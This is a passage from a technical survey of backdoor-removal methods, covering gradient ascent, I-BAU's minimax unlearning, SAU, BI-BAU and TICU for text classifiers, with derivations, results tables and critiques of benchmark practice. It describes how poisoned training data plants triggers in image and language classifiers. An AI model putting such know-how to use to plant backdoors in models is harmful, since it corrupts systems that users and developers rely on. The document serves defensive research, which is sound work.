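Gradient ascent can leave the trigger in control of the model but leading to a different wrong label, a problem that relabelling avoids. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) call this trigger shifting in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*. In the earlier example of the stamped 7, an ascent step lowers the score for 4 by 0.10 and raises the scores for 1 and 7 by 0.06 and 0.04. The wrong label 1 gains more than the right one because it started with a higher probability. The attack success rate counts only the original target, so it would fall even if every stamped 7 were classified as a 1. Liu and colleagues show example images returning to their correct labels within eight iterations, but their tables don't rule out shifting elsewhere.

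Ascent also has no natural stopping point. As the probability of 4 approaches zero, the push on its score gets stronger, and the loss can grow without limit. Abdelraheem and colleagues found that one or two epochs of ascent on the planted trigger could match their own method, but that continuing often sharply reduced clean accuracy. Ascent was even less reliable with reconstructed triggers. In the larger of two CLIP models, ascent on the planted trigger removed a blended backdoor completely, while ascent on a reconstructed trigger left it working on 99.93% of images. Subtracting the weight change, with the same kind of reconstruction, reduced that rate to 1.20%.

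BAERASER's penalty limits the loss of clean accuracy, but the defender has to choose its strength without knowing the attack success rate. For the Trojan Attack on CIFAR-10, a very weak penalty cut the attack success rate to 4.36% but lowered clean accuracy from about 84% to 63%. A very strong penalty kept clean accuracy at 76% but left the attack success rate at 30%.

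## Searching and repairing together: minimax unlearning

Fine-tuning on a reconstructed trigger teaches the model to ignore one pattern, which the defender chose before the repair began. The defender can't tell from this training whether another pattern still activates the backdoor. In minimax unlearning, the defender therefore searches again after each small repair. In I-BAU (implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning), Zeng and colleagues search for the single change that does the most damage across all the clean images.

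### One perturbation for every image

The defender looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of H(δ, θ) ], with H(δ, θ) = (1/n)·Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

The xᵢ are the n clean images, the yᵢ are their correct labels, f_θ is the model and L is the cross-entropy loss. The defender adds the same perturbation δ, a grid of numbers, to the pixel values of every image. Its size ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The inner maximization finds the largest average loss that a perturbation of size at most C can cause, and the outer minimization chooses the weights θ that make this loss as small as possible.

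Zeng and colleagues set C to 10, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the limit allows every value to change by about 0.18, or 33 pixels to change completely from black to white.

The formula closely resembles the one for adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial examples. But adversarial training finds a separate perturbation for each image. In the following invented example, the defender has three clean images and compares four perturbations by the loss they cause.

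| Perturbation | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| B | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| D, the planted trigger | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Adversarial training would use perturbation A on the first image, B on the second and C on the third, so it would never train on D, the planted trigger. I-BAU has to use the same perturbation on all three images, so it uses D.

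Zeng and colleagues describe Neural Cleanse as the special case in which the defender carries out each part of the formula only once. The match is only approximate, because Neural Cleanse penalises the size of the mask instead of setting a limit, and its patterns replace pixels instead of adding to them. It also lowers the loss for a chosen target label, while I-BAU raises the loss for the correct label and so doesn't need to guess the target.

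The loss is always computed against the correct labels, so the repair can't succeed by moving triggered images from one wrong label to another, as gradient ascent might. Zeng and colleagues plotted a network's internal features before and after one round of I-BAU. Images with the BadNets square were separate from clean images of the same class before the round and grouped with them afterwards.

### Correcting for an unfinished search

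The simplest way to solve a minimax problem is to alternate between searching and training. The defender finds the worst perturbation for the current model, takes one training step with that perturbation held fixed, and searches again. Danskin's theorem justifies holding the perturbation fixed if the search finds the true maximum. Changing θ also moves the maximum, but the loss there is flat with respect to the perturbation, so a small movement doesn't affect the gradient.

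Zeng and colleagues tried this with an existing algorithm for universal perturbations. Over 20 runs on a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor, the attack success rate fell slowly and erratically, and it differed widely between runs. One reason they give is that the algorithm computes a perturbation for each image and adds them together, so they can cancel out. The other is that a search of limited length rarely reaches the maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply.

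I-BAU corrects for the second problem. Let δ(θ) be the perturbation that the search returns for a model with weights θ. A change in θ alters the loss in two ways: the model responds differently to the current perturbation, and the search returns a different perturbation. By the chain rule, the full gradient is

∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ

The first term is the direct gradient, which ordinary training uses. The second, the indirect gradient, multiplies the gradient of the loss with respect to δ by the response Jacobian dδ/dθ, which describes how the perturbation changes with the weights. Zeng and colleagues call the sum the implicit hypergradient.

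The defender can't easily measure the response Jacobian, but can derive it from a condition on the search. If the search always ends where the loss is flat in δ, then ∂H/∂δ = 0 at δ(θ) for every θ nearby. Differentiating this equation with respect to θ gives

∂²H/∂δ² · dδ/dθ + ∂²H/∂δ∂θ = 0

and therefore

dδ/dθ = −(∂²H/∂δ²)⁻¹ · ∂²H/∂δ∂θ

This is an application of the implicit function theorem, and it requires that the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, has an inverse.

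A case with one weight and a perturbation of one number shows the effect. Let

H = θδ − δ²/2 + (θ − 1)²/2

and let θ = 2. The slope in δ is θ − δ, so the loss is highest at δ = 2. Suppose the search stops early, at δ = 1, where the slope is still 1.

- The direct gradient is δ + θ − 1 = 2.
- The second derivative in δ is −1 and the mixed derivative is 1, so the response is −(−1)⁻¹ × 1 = 1.
- The indirect gradient is the response times the slope, 1 × 1 = 1.
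- The sum is 3.

If the search had reached δ = 2, the direct gradient would have been 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 and the indirect gradient would have been zero. The correction therefore gives the gradient at the true maximum even though the search stopped halfway.

The formula for the response assumes that the slope in δ is zero, but the indirect term vanishes when the slope is zero, so the correction only has an effect when its own assumption is false. It still works in the example because it predicts how much the direct gradient will change between the current δ and the flat point. Dividing the slope by the curvature and reversing the sign gives a Newton step, an estimate of how far away the flat point is. Here that estimate is 1, exactly the distance from δ = 1 to δ = 2. The mixed derivative then converts the distance into a change in the direct gradient. The prediction is exact because H is quadratic.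 For a neural network it is an approximation, which Zeng and colleagues defend by analogy with other methods that use second derivatives and tolerate errors in them.

Calculating the matrices in full would take a lot of computation. Zeng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has roughly 300,000 weights, so its response Jacobian would contain nearly a billion numbers. The defender needs only the Jacobian's product with the slope. To get it, they first solve a system of equations for the Newton step, a list of 3,072 numbers, by repeatedly improving a guess. They then multiply the result by the mixed derivatives. Standard software can do both without storing either matrix, and Zeng and colleagues improve the guess only five times.

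Each round of I-BAU starts with a perturbation of zero, adjusts it for a few steps to increase the loss, calculates the corrected gradient and updates the weights once. The example run in the published code, reds-lab's *I-BAU*, uses three rounds.

### What the theorems prove and assume

Zeng and colleagues prove three theorems. The first bounds the gap between the calculated hypergradient (the corrected gradient) and the exact one, and the bound shrinks towards zero as the search takes more steps. This theorem doesn't guarantee that the repaired model will be free of backdoors.

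The theorem also requires the loss to be strongly convex in δ, meaning shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. But I-BAU searches for the highest point, and a search that climbs settles on a single answer only if the loss is shaped like a dome. The paper may just have a sign wrong, since the argument makes sense for a dome. Even so, the loss of a neural network generally has neither shape.

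The correction also depends on which way the loss curves in δ. Where it curves upward, the Newton step leads towards a low point, so the forecast perturbation does less damage. The cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier curves upward in δ everywhere.

The flatness condition can also fail when the search works perfectly, because the worst allowed perturbation may lie on the limit C, where the loss is still rising. In the example with one weight, suppose δ can't exceed 1. The worst allowed perturbation is δ = 1, where the loss has a slope of 1 in δ. Since δ stays at 1 if θ changes slightly, the correct gradient is the direct one, 2. The formula still adds 1 and gives 3.

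A larger limit makes this less likely for a loss with a peak. Zeng and colleagues also recommend a large limit, but for a different reason. They tested limits of 0.5, 5, 10 and 20, and no limit at all, on a traffic-sign model whose planted watermark had a norm of 8.7. Limits above 8.7 removed the backdoor, and raising the limit further hardly affected clean accuracy.

Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether the correction is accurate enough. In the same test as the simple alternating method, I-BAU reduced the attack success rate quickly and smoothly, often in a single round. But I-BAU also replaced the algorithm that finds the perturbation, so some or all of the improvement could have come from the better search rather than the correction.

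The second theorem, for linear classifiers, and the third, for neural networks, relate a model's resistance to perturbations on the clean set to its resistance on new images. In both, the error rate on new perturbed images is, with high probability, at most the share of perturbed clean-set images that the model gets wrong or barely right, plus a term that shrinks as the clean set grows.

For linear classifiers, the allowance is smaller than in a comparable result for adversarial training, because a shared perturbation gives the attacker much less freedom than a separate one for each image. The adversarial training result has an extra factor of √d, where d is the number of input values, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images. In the proof for neural networks, Zeng and colleagues can treat the shared perturbation as a few more parameters of the model.

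The guarantees are still weak in practice. Both theorems' allowances include the term 3·√(ln(1/ξ)/2n), where n is the number of clean images and ξ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With ξ at 5%, this term alone is about 5 percentage points for 5,000 clean images and 37 points for 100. The neural-network version adds a term containing the product of all the layers' norms, a product that is typically far too large for the guarantee to be informative.

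Zeng and colleagues also measured the difference in error between the clean set and new images, using the planted trigger. It fell from 1.67 points with 500 clean images to 0.35 with 5,000, as the theory predicts. The difference was also smaller in wider networks, which they describe as consistent with the third theorem. But the theorem allows a larger difference as width increases, so the measured trend is the opposite of the theorem's, although it comes from only three networks of different designs.

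A low loss on the perturbations that the search finds shows that the model is safe on the clean set only if no worse perturbation exists within the limit, and a short search can't rule one out.

### Tests on small image classifiers

The main experiments used a small VGG network with six convolutional layers. Zeng and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data and took 5,000 images from the test set as the defender's clean set. They tested on the remaining images, 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and 7,630 for the German traffic signs (GTSRB). Besides familiar triggers, they used two that keep the change to an image small, one under the L0 norm and the other under the L2 norm, and a "smooth" one designed to leave no unusual traces in an image's frequencies. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10.

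| Planted trigger | Attack success before | After Neural Cleanse | After TABOR | After I-BAU | Clean accuracy before | After I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets square | 98.28% | 8.76% | 8.12% | 12.30% | 84.94% | 83.35% |
| Hello Kitty blend | 99.78% | 33.96% | 21.26% | 12.96% | 84.82% | 82.30% |
| Invisible, L0 | 100% | 8.78% | 8.16% | 9.54% | 85.36% | 84.08% |
| Invisible, L2 | 100% | 8.08% | 11.64% | 7.48% | 85.26% | 83.48% |
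| Smooth | 99.24% | 46.88% | 45.94% | 18.30% | 85.34% | 83.46% |
| Trojan square | 99.66% | 8.02% | 7.06% | 9.82% | 84.76% | 83.18% |
| Trojan watermark | 99.96% | 6.02% | 49.26% | 3.42% | 84.92% | 83.58% |
| BadNets square, all-to-all | 85.02% | 82.88% | no trigger found | 10.46% | 86.38% | 80.34% |

I-BAU's advantage is consistency. It brought the attack success rate below 20% for every trigger. Neural Cleanse and TABOR did slightly better on three of the triggers, but each left others largely intact. I-BAU's weakest result was 18.30%, for the smooth trigger. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the rest, did better on that trigger, at 9.44%, but failed against every other trigger in the table.

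Many of the remaining rates are close to 10%, which Zeng and colleagues treat as the level of random guessing. If the test included images of the target class, a clean model would also score about 10%. In that case, a rate of 12% would mean that the trigger hardly works any more, and the 3.42% for the watermark would mean that the repaired model had learned to avoid the target label whenever the watermark is present. If the test left out images of the target class, a model with 83% accuracy should give the target label to only about 2% of images, and 12% would suggest that part of the backdoor remains.

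On CIFAR-10, accuracy tends to fall as I-BAU continues, so Zeng and colleagues report the attack success rate after I-BAU at the point where accuracy had dropped to about that of the most effective rival defense. For the BadNets square, that rival was TABOR, with an accuracy of 83.78%. Matching accuracy makes the comparison fairer, but a defender couldn't use this method to decide when to stop, because they would need the planted trigger to identify the most effective rival.

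The traffic-sign models were easier to repair. After 100 rounds of I-BAU, the success rates of all eight attacks were between 0.04% and 5.11%. Accuracy rose slightly in every model, presumably because the 5,000 clean images also served as extra training data. TABOR did about as well on six attacks but left the blend attack at 33.32% and the all-to-all attack at 47.07%.

The benefit of not searching for a target label is clearest in the all-to-all attack. Every label is a target, but a single perturbation, the square, still causes errors on nearly every image, and I-BAU only needs to find such a perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the repair took more rounds than for a single target and lowered accuracy by 6 points. On traffic signs, accuracy rose from 97.10% to 99.13%, and the attack's success rate fell from 95.42% to 0.04%.

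Zeng and colleagues also planted all seven triggers in one model, each with its own target. On CIFAR-10, this made seven of the ten labels targets, and Neural Cleanse found no trigger. I-BAU needed more than 200 rounds to reduce the average attack success rate from 98.37% to 12.96%, and accuracy fell from 85.96% to 77.44%. Neural attention distillation, which fine-tunes one copy of the model and trains another to imitate its internal activity, reduced the success rate to 10.93% with the same accuracy. On traffic signs, where seven of the 43 labels were targets, I-BAU reduced the average success rate to 4.18% and raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

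### Few clean images and short running times

With fewer clean images, I-BAU still removed the backdoor but lost more accuracy. The test used the Trojan watermark on CIFAR-10, where the original model had an accuracy of 84.92% and an attack success rate of 99.96%.

| Clean images | Attack success after I-BAU | Clean accuracy after I-BAU | Attack success after Neural Cleanse | Clean accuracy after Neural Cleanse |
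|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 6.96% | 82.21% | 6.53% | 78.39% |
| 500 | 5.20% | 80.07% | 25.66% | 78.24% |
| 100 | 4.00% | 76.90% | 99.92% | 84.10% |

With 100 images, two other methods also removed the backdoor, but they left accuracies of about 70% and 36%. I-BAU's result is impressive for ten images per class, but it may not extend to other triggers. Zeng and colleagues observe that I-BAU finds the two Trojan triggers more easily than the others, because the attacker optimised them to excite the network. The test of lower poisoning rates also used the watermark, and I-BAU left attack success rates of 9.78% when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the data and 13.08% at 0.5%.

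For a single target, I-BAU was the fastest method. The times below are averages in seconds until the attack success rate fell below 20%.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Fine-pruning | 45 | 84 |
| Neural attention distillation | 80 | 79 |
| Neural Cleanse | 385 | 1,865 |
| TABOR | 1,123 | 3,530 |

With 43 labels instead of 10, Neural Cleanse and TABOR take three to five times as long, while I-BAU's time hardly changes. By these timings, I-BAU is about 7 times faster than the most efficient alternative on CIFAR-10 and 10 times faster on traffic signs, although Zeng and colleagues claim it is more than 13 times faster.

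These times are for one round, and a defender who can't measure the attack success rate can't tell whether one round was enough. If later rounds take as long as the first, the 100 rounds used for the traffic-sign results would take about 13 minutes, less than half the time Neural Cleanse takes. The number of rounds needed can also depend on the hardware. Zeng and colleagues report that the same experiments needed more rounds on two other models of graphics card.

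### Results in independent benchmarks

Independent tests broadly confirm that I-BAU removes many backdoors, but they show a larger loss of accuracy. In the largest comparison, *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran 16 defences against 12 attacks on four datasets and four network designs, poisoning between 0.1% and 10% of the training data. They found that I-BAU did relatively well at all five poisoning rates, except against a few attacks, and changing its main setting made little difference. The documentation for their version, BackdoorBench's *defense.i_bau*, lists a default of up to ten rounds, far fewer than the 100 or 200 in some of the original experiments.

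Wu and colleagues combine the two standard measurements into one score:

(max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in accuracy) + 1) / 2

Zeng and colleagues' result for the BadNets square on CIFAR-10 would score (0.860 − 0.016 + 1) / 2 = 0.92. A defence that changed nothing would score 0.5. The score gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of attack success, which favours aggressive repairs. Most defences scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three smaller datasets. Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on small datasets that are also in *BackdoorBench*, so good results on those datasets don't guarantee good results on larger problems.

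In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) asked how much of the lost accuracy comes from removing a backdoor. They used the BackdoorBench software to train eleven CIFAR-10 models with a BadNets backdoor. For each one, they trained a second model in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant the backdoor. They then applied the same defences to both models.

I-BAU brought the attack success rate below 5% in all eleven backdoored models. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.85 points in those models and 5.70 points in the twins, which had no backdoor. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from what I-BAU does to any network, so a defender who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor should expect to lose roughly 4 to 6 points either way. I-BAU lowered the twins' accuracy more than any of the other seven defences, except one that ruined most of the twins it was applied to.

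The losses also varied considerably between runs. Xu and colleagues could predict a twin's final accuracy fairly well from another clean model trained in the same way for some defences, such as plain fine-tuning. They could not do this for I-BAU, and they recommend averaging over several runs. A defender with one model to repair could run I-BAU several times and keep the most accurate result, but would still have to check that the backdoor was gone.

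Plain fine-tuning on clean images also cleared all eleven models, and it lowered their accuracy by only about 1 point. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that clean fine-tuning left most BadNets backdoors intact, but they trained for only one epoch, which explains part of the difference. The poisoning rate, 10% in Xu and colleagues' experiment, may also matter. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning works much better at 10% than at somewhat lower rates. They suggest that a heavily poisoned network fits its clean images less well, so further training changes its weights more. A BadNets square at a high poisoning rate is therefore too easy a test to show whether searching for perturbations is worthwhile.

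I-BAU's average drop in accuracy can also hide much larger drops in single classes. Song, Song and colleagues (*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, 2026) repaired models with clean data equal to 5% of the training set and measured each class's accuracy before and after. The table compares I-BAU with plain fine-tuning on BadNets backdoors, averaged over three repairs.

| Dataset and method | Attack success after | Change in overall accuracy | Largest loss in one class |
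|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, I-BAU | 3.57% | −2.28 points | 9.23 points |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | 3.00% | −0.56 points | 2.60 points |
| CIFAR-100, I-BAU | 0.77% | −4.60 points | 29.00 points |
| CIFAR-100, fine-tuning | 1.81% | −0.58 points | 13.67 points |
| GTSRB, I-BAU | 0.01% | −1.01 points | 29.44 points |
| GTSRB, fine-tuning | 1.92% | +0.47 points | 7.52 points |

On traffic signs, I-BAU nearly eliminated the attack and lowered overall accuracy by only 1 point, but accuracy on one kind of sign fell by 29 points. This was the largest single-class loss among the six methods in the BadNets test on this dataset. In all three repairs, the class that lost the most accuracy was not the attacker's target, so checking only the suspected target would have missed the loss.

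Fine-tuning looks better throughout this table, but it failed against triggers that a network generates separately for each image. Song and colleagues could not get the success rate of those attacks below 10% on any of the three datasets with fine-tuning, whereas I-BAU reduced it below 10% on all three. Later methods, including BI-BAU in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), build on the same kind of unlearning as I-BAU.

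The benchmark figures are probably somewhat better than a defender would achieve. Song and colleagues saved each model after different numbers of I-BAU rounds and reported the most accurate version with an attack success rate of at most 10%. They could select that version only because they had the planted trigger. A defender with held-out clean images can measure the losses in each class, but can't tell from those images how many rounds are enough to remove the backdoor. *SoK* (2025), a review of how 183 papers evaluate backdoor defences, concludes that current practice may substantially overestimate how well the defences work.

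## Later forms of adversarial unlearning

I-BAU trains a model against one perturbation shared by every clean image, which suits a fixed trigger such as the white square. When an attacker computes a new trigger for each input, no single perturbation reproduces the attack. Two later methods, SAU and BI-BAU, therefore search for a separate perturbation for each image, as ordinary adversarial training does. They compare the model being repaired with a frozen copy of the backdoored model to avoid training on weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor. A third method, TICU, is for text classifiers and gets its triggers from the poisoned training data.

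### Errors that the original and repaired models share

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, start from the observation that if a backdoor survives repair, its trigger makes the original and repaired models give the same wrong label. For example, if the trigger made the original model label a picture of a 7 as a 4, the repaired model also labels it as a 4. Wei and colleagues call an input that both models mislabel in the same way a shared adversarial example. An input that only the repaired model mislabels, or that the two models mislabel differently, can't be a surviving case of the backdoor.

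The attack success rate after repair can't exceed the share of images that have a shared adversarial example plus the share on which the trigger failed before the repair. If the trigger originally worked on 97% of images, the second share is at most 3 percentage points. This limit holds only if the triggered images are within the range of perturbations that the defender considers.

The method, SAU, chooses the weights θ of the repaired model to minimise

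(1/n)·Σ [ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) − log(1 − p_θ(ỹᵢ | xᵢ + εᵢ)) ]

where ỹᵢ is the label that the frozen model gives to the perturbed image. The second term applies only when ỹᵢ is wrong. Each perturbation εᵢ is the one that, within the size limit, maximises

0.005·[ L(f_θ(xᵢ + ε), yᵢ) + L(f_b(xᵢ + ε), yᵢ) ] − JS(f_θ(xᵢ + ε), f_b(xᵢ + ε))

Here f_b is the frozen model, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first part rewards perturbations that fool both models, and the second rewards agreement between them.

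In each update, the defender takes a batch of clean images and adjusts a perturbation for each image in five steps, changing no pixel value by more than 0.2. The defender then changes the weights once, to make the frozen model's wrong labels less likely on the perturbed images while preserving the right labels on the clean ones. The two models start out identical, so all adversarial examples are shared before the first weight change.

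SAU pushes the model away from a wrong label without pushing it towards the right one. For the stamped 7 in the earlier example, the model assigned probabilities of 0.90 to 4, 0.06 to 1 and 0.04 to 7. A step on SAU's second term lowers the score for 4 by 0.90 and raises the score for 1 by 0.54 and for 7 by 0.36. Unlike in gradient ascent, the push fades as the probability of 4 approaches zero, but the wrong label 1 still gains more than the right label 7.

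Wei and colleagues accept this weakness to preserve accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, they kept SAU's search but trained on the perturbed images with their correct labels. This also removed the backdoors, but clean accuracy was 13 to 15 points lower than with SAU. When they kept SAU's repair but used an ordinary adversarial search, the attacks still succeeded on 29 to 69% of images, so removing the backdoor depends on the search for shared examples.

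### SAU's results against I-BAU

The table shows Wei and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with a VGG19 network, 10% poisoned data and clean data equal to 5% of the training set. "Correct" is the share of triggered images that receive their true label.

| Planted trigger | Attack success before | After I-BAU | Correct after I-BAU | After SAU | Correct after SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets square | 95.93% | 25.72% | 63.24% | 0.08% | 32.77% |
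| Blended picture | 99.12% | 59.86% | 32.31% | 1.32% | 23.74% |
| Input-aware, generated for each image | 94.59% | 26.22% | 42.51% | 12.49% | 46.19% |
| Smooth, low-frequency | 93.93% | 79.10% | 18.04% | 6.43% | 72.51% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 99.80% | 90.89% | 5.27% | 0.11% | 10.82% |
| Sample-specific noise | 91.86% | 3.74% | 76.98% | 1.66% | 78.70% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 88.90% | 25.83% | 67.87% | 5.32% | 83.37% |
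| Average | 94.88% | 44.48% | 43.75% | 3.92% | 49.73% |

SAU does far better on attack success, and its average clean accuracy is less than 1 point below I-BAU's. But the trigger often still disrupts the model, as the two columns of correct labels show. After SAU, the BadNets square hardly ever produces the target label, yet two-thirds of stamped images get some other wrong label. I-BAU leaves more of the original attack but labels nearly twice as many of these images correctly. A blended picture makes an image harder to recognise even for a clean model, but a small square shouldn't have this large an effect.

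The amount of training may also have favoured SAU. Wei and colleagues ran SAU for 100 epochs. They ran I-BAU with BackdoorBench's default settings, and the documentation for that version lists at most ten rounds.

On Tiny ImageNet, with a different network, SAU reduced the success rates of the BadNets, blended, input-aware and smooth triggers to below 1%, compared with 56 to 98% for I-BAU. It failed against WaNet. The warp's largest change to a pixel averaged 0.348 on this dataset, well above SAU's limit of 0.2, but 0.172 on CIFAR-10, where SAU did remove WaNet. To set the limit, the defender has to guess how large the trigger might be, but doesn't need to know the trigger itself.

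### Repair as deliberate forgetting

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* uses ideas from continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another. In catastrophic forgetting, training on a new task destroys what a model learned from an earlier one. Researchers usually try to prevent this, but here the defender wants the model to forget only the backdoor.

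The paper treats the model's history as three tasks in sequence: the clean task, the backdoor and the repair. A poisoned model actually learns the first two together, and it usually learns the backdoor within a few epochs. The researchers argue that the order doesn't matter if the two tasks hardly interfere with each other. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on the clean task and a BadNets backdoor in both orders, mixing in a few examples of the other task, and got similar final accuracy and attack success. This supports the assumption for BadNets, but other attacks entangle the two tasks much more.

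Under one definition, backdoor unlearning is complete if the repaired model gives the same outputs as a model trained only on the clean task, for both clean and triggered inputs. This is stricter than requiring a low attack success rate. For example, if the attacker wants sevens stamped with the trigger to be labeled 4, a repaired model that labels them 1 defeats the attack but doesn't meet the definition. A defender has neither the clean model nor the triggered inputs, so they can aim for this standard but can't test whether they have met it. The definition also covers only outputs, so two models could both meet it and still differ in how easily an attacker could restore the backdoor.

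The researchers approximate the network as linear in its weights to find out what kind of repair would meet this standard. Suppose a model has two weights, and changing them by (a, b) changes its output by a on clean images and by a + b on triggered images. Poisoning changes the weights by (0, 5), which raises the output by 5 on triggered images only. A repair of (0, −5) reverses this without changing the output on clean images. A repair of (−5, 0) also restores the output on triggered images, but it lowers the output on clean images by 5.

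The repair should therefore oppose the weight change that created the backdoor and be at right angles to the clean task. The paper calls this condition necessary, but its derivation shows only that it is sufficient, because in a network with millions of weights many other changes would have the same effect on a limited set of inputs. The linear approximation is most accurate for very wide networks.

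### How BI-BAU looks for the backdoor

The algorithm is called BI-BAU, for blind inversion–backdoor adversarial unlearning. Ideally, the defender would train on images that the backdoored model gets wrong and a clean model gets right, as true triggered images do. Since they have no clean model, they use the model under repair in its place and expect it to become a better substitute as the repair continues. For each image, they look for a perturbation with three properties:

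- It makes the frozen backdoored model give the target label, or any wrong label if the defender doesn't know the target.
- It leaves the model under repair predicting the true label, with probabilities close to those that the frozen model gives the unaltered image.
- It shifts the image's internal features in the direction w_b − w, where w_b and w are the final-layer weights of the frozen and current models. This difference stands in for what the poisoning added.

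SAU looks for perturbed images that fool both models, while BI-BAU looks for ones that fool only the original. BI-BAU then trains on these images with their true labels. It adds a penalty for changing weights that matter for clean images, much like the one in BAERASER, and a reward for changing weights that matter for the perturbed images.

The paper compares the methods on the same poisoned models, again with clean data equal to 5% of the training set. Each cell lists the attack success rate, then clean accuracy, both averaged over eight attacks, or seven for the traffic signs (GTSRB). The BI-BAU figures are for the version that isn't given the target label.

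| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.6% / 89.9% | 99.4% / 47.2% | 86.8% / 96.7% |
| I-BAU | 33.8% / 86.8% | 46.5% / 37.0% | 39.9% / 95.6% |
| SAU | 10.0% / 83.8% | 22.0% / 37.8% | 12.1% / 94.9% |
| BI-BAU | 1.4% / 85.6% | 4.4% / 41.1% | 3.5% / 93.9% |

The BI-BAU entry for Tiny ImageNet is recalculated from the results for individual attacks. The averages printed in the paper, 1.90% and 39.78%, don't match those results.

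Much of BI-BAU's advantage is against clean-label attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. The network then learns the trigger together with the class's real features. On CIFAR-10, one such attack, the SIG stripes, still succeeded 93.62% of the time after I-BAU and 35.22% after SAU, but only 0.51% after BI-BAU. BI-BAU also lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, which is expected when the clean task and the backdoor share features.

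These results probably overstate what a defender could achieve, because the researchers changed BI-BAU's settings for the difficult attacks. For SIG and several others, they allowed more overlap between the perturbation and an image's own features, used a learning rate five times as high, and cut the penalty that protects clean accuracy to a hundredth of its usual weight. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose settings this way. The researchers also designed an attack that pulls triggered images towards the features of the target class. BI-BAU reduced its success rate to about 6%, but accuracy fell by 17.6 points.

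By the standard measures, BI-BAU's extra terms add little to ordinary adversarial training. In a test on four attacks, the average success rate was 5.3% after ordinary training and 1.6% after BI-BAU. The gap was much wider after an attacker fine-tuned the repaired models on a few poisoned images, which raised the rate to 66% for ordinary training but only 5.5% for BI-BAU. However, BI-BAU does not always remove a backdoor completely. In the same kind of fine-tuning test on Tiny ImageNet, the SIG attack's success rate returned to 97%.

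### Making a text classifier ignore a trigger

Chapagain and colleagues designed TICU, short for trigger-invariant contrastive unlearning, to avoid trigger shifting, in which gradient ascent only redirects the trigger to another wrong label. For each clean text x, the defender makes a copy xᵗ with a trigger t inserted, such as "A cinematic disaster cf." for the review "A cinematic disaster." They then train the model to treat both versions alike by minimising

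L(f(x), y) + KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p) + 0.1·[1 − cos(h(x), h(xᵗ))] + 0.05·‖θ − θ₀‖²

The first term preserves accuracy on clean text. In the next two, p and q are the model's predicted probabilities for the clean and triggered versions of a text, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when p and q are the same. The cosine term compares the model's internal representations h of the two versions, and the last term keeps the weights θ close to their starting values θ₀.

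Trigger shifting changes the predicted probabilities, so this loss penalises it whichever label becomes more likely. If the divergence KL(p‖q) for a pair is at most 0.02, the trigger can't change any label's probability by more than 10 percentage points. Training is meant to make the divergence that small for triggers drawn from a chosen distribution, but it doesn't guarantee this for other triggers.

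The defender therefore has to know the trigger or recover a good approximation. Chapagain and colleagues ran a detector called CUBE on the poisoned training data. It groups texts by their internal representations and flags small, compact clusters. For word or phrase triggers, they took the words or word sequences that were unusually common in the flagged texts. For a trigger that was a rare sentence structure, they used the structure itself. With this method, the defender needs poisoned examples, which the defenders in the image experiments don't have, and has to be right about the kind of trigger. If the attacker used a sentence structure and the defender inserts suspicious words, the model learns to ignore the words and may still respond to the structure.

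Chapagain and colleagues acknowledge that detection errors may weaken the repair, but they didn't measure the detector's accuracy or repeat the repair with the true triggers. A poor result could therefore come from either the detection or the repair.

They tested TICU on 45 combinations of five language models, three datasets and three attacks. They compared it with gradient ascent, a more stable version of gradient ascent and a method that trains the model to avoid unwanted outputs. Their main measure is the difference in accuracy on triggered text between the repaired model and one retrained on clean data, so it also captures shifts to other labels. TICU had a smaller difference than the strongest rival in 30 combinations, but by attack success rate it did better in fewer than half.

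Sentence-structure triggers were the hardest to remove. After TICU, 17 to 69% of the rewritten texts from other classes still received the target label. Some of these errors are unrelated to the backdoor, since rewriting a sentence can obscure its meaning. In the worst case, however, the Mistral model classified only 47% of rewritten news articles correctly, compared with 79% for a retrained model, so a large part of the backdoor must have survived.

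Removing the penalty on weight changes raised the attack success rate sharply, in one case from 9% to 41%, even though the penalty holds the model close to its poisoned state. Chapagain and colleagues say the penalty prevents trigger shifting. That can't be the whole explanation, because a shift to other labels would lower the success rate for the original target.

### How the three methods differ

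| | SAU | BI-BAU | TICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender searches for | A perturbation for each image that gives both models the same wrong label | A perturbation for each image that fools only the original model | Nothing during the repair; the triggers come from detected poisoned texts |
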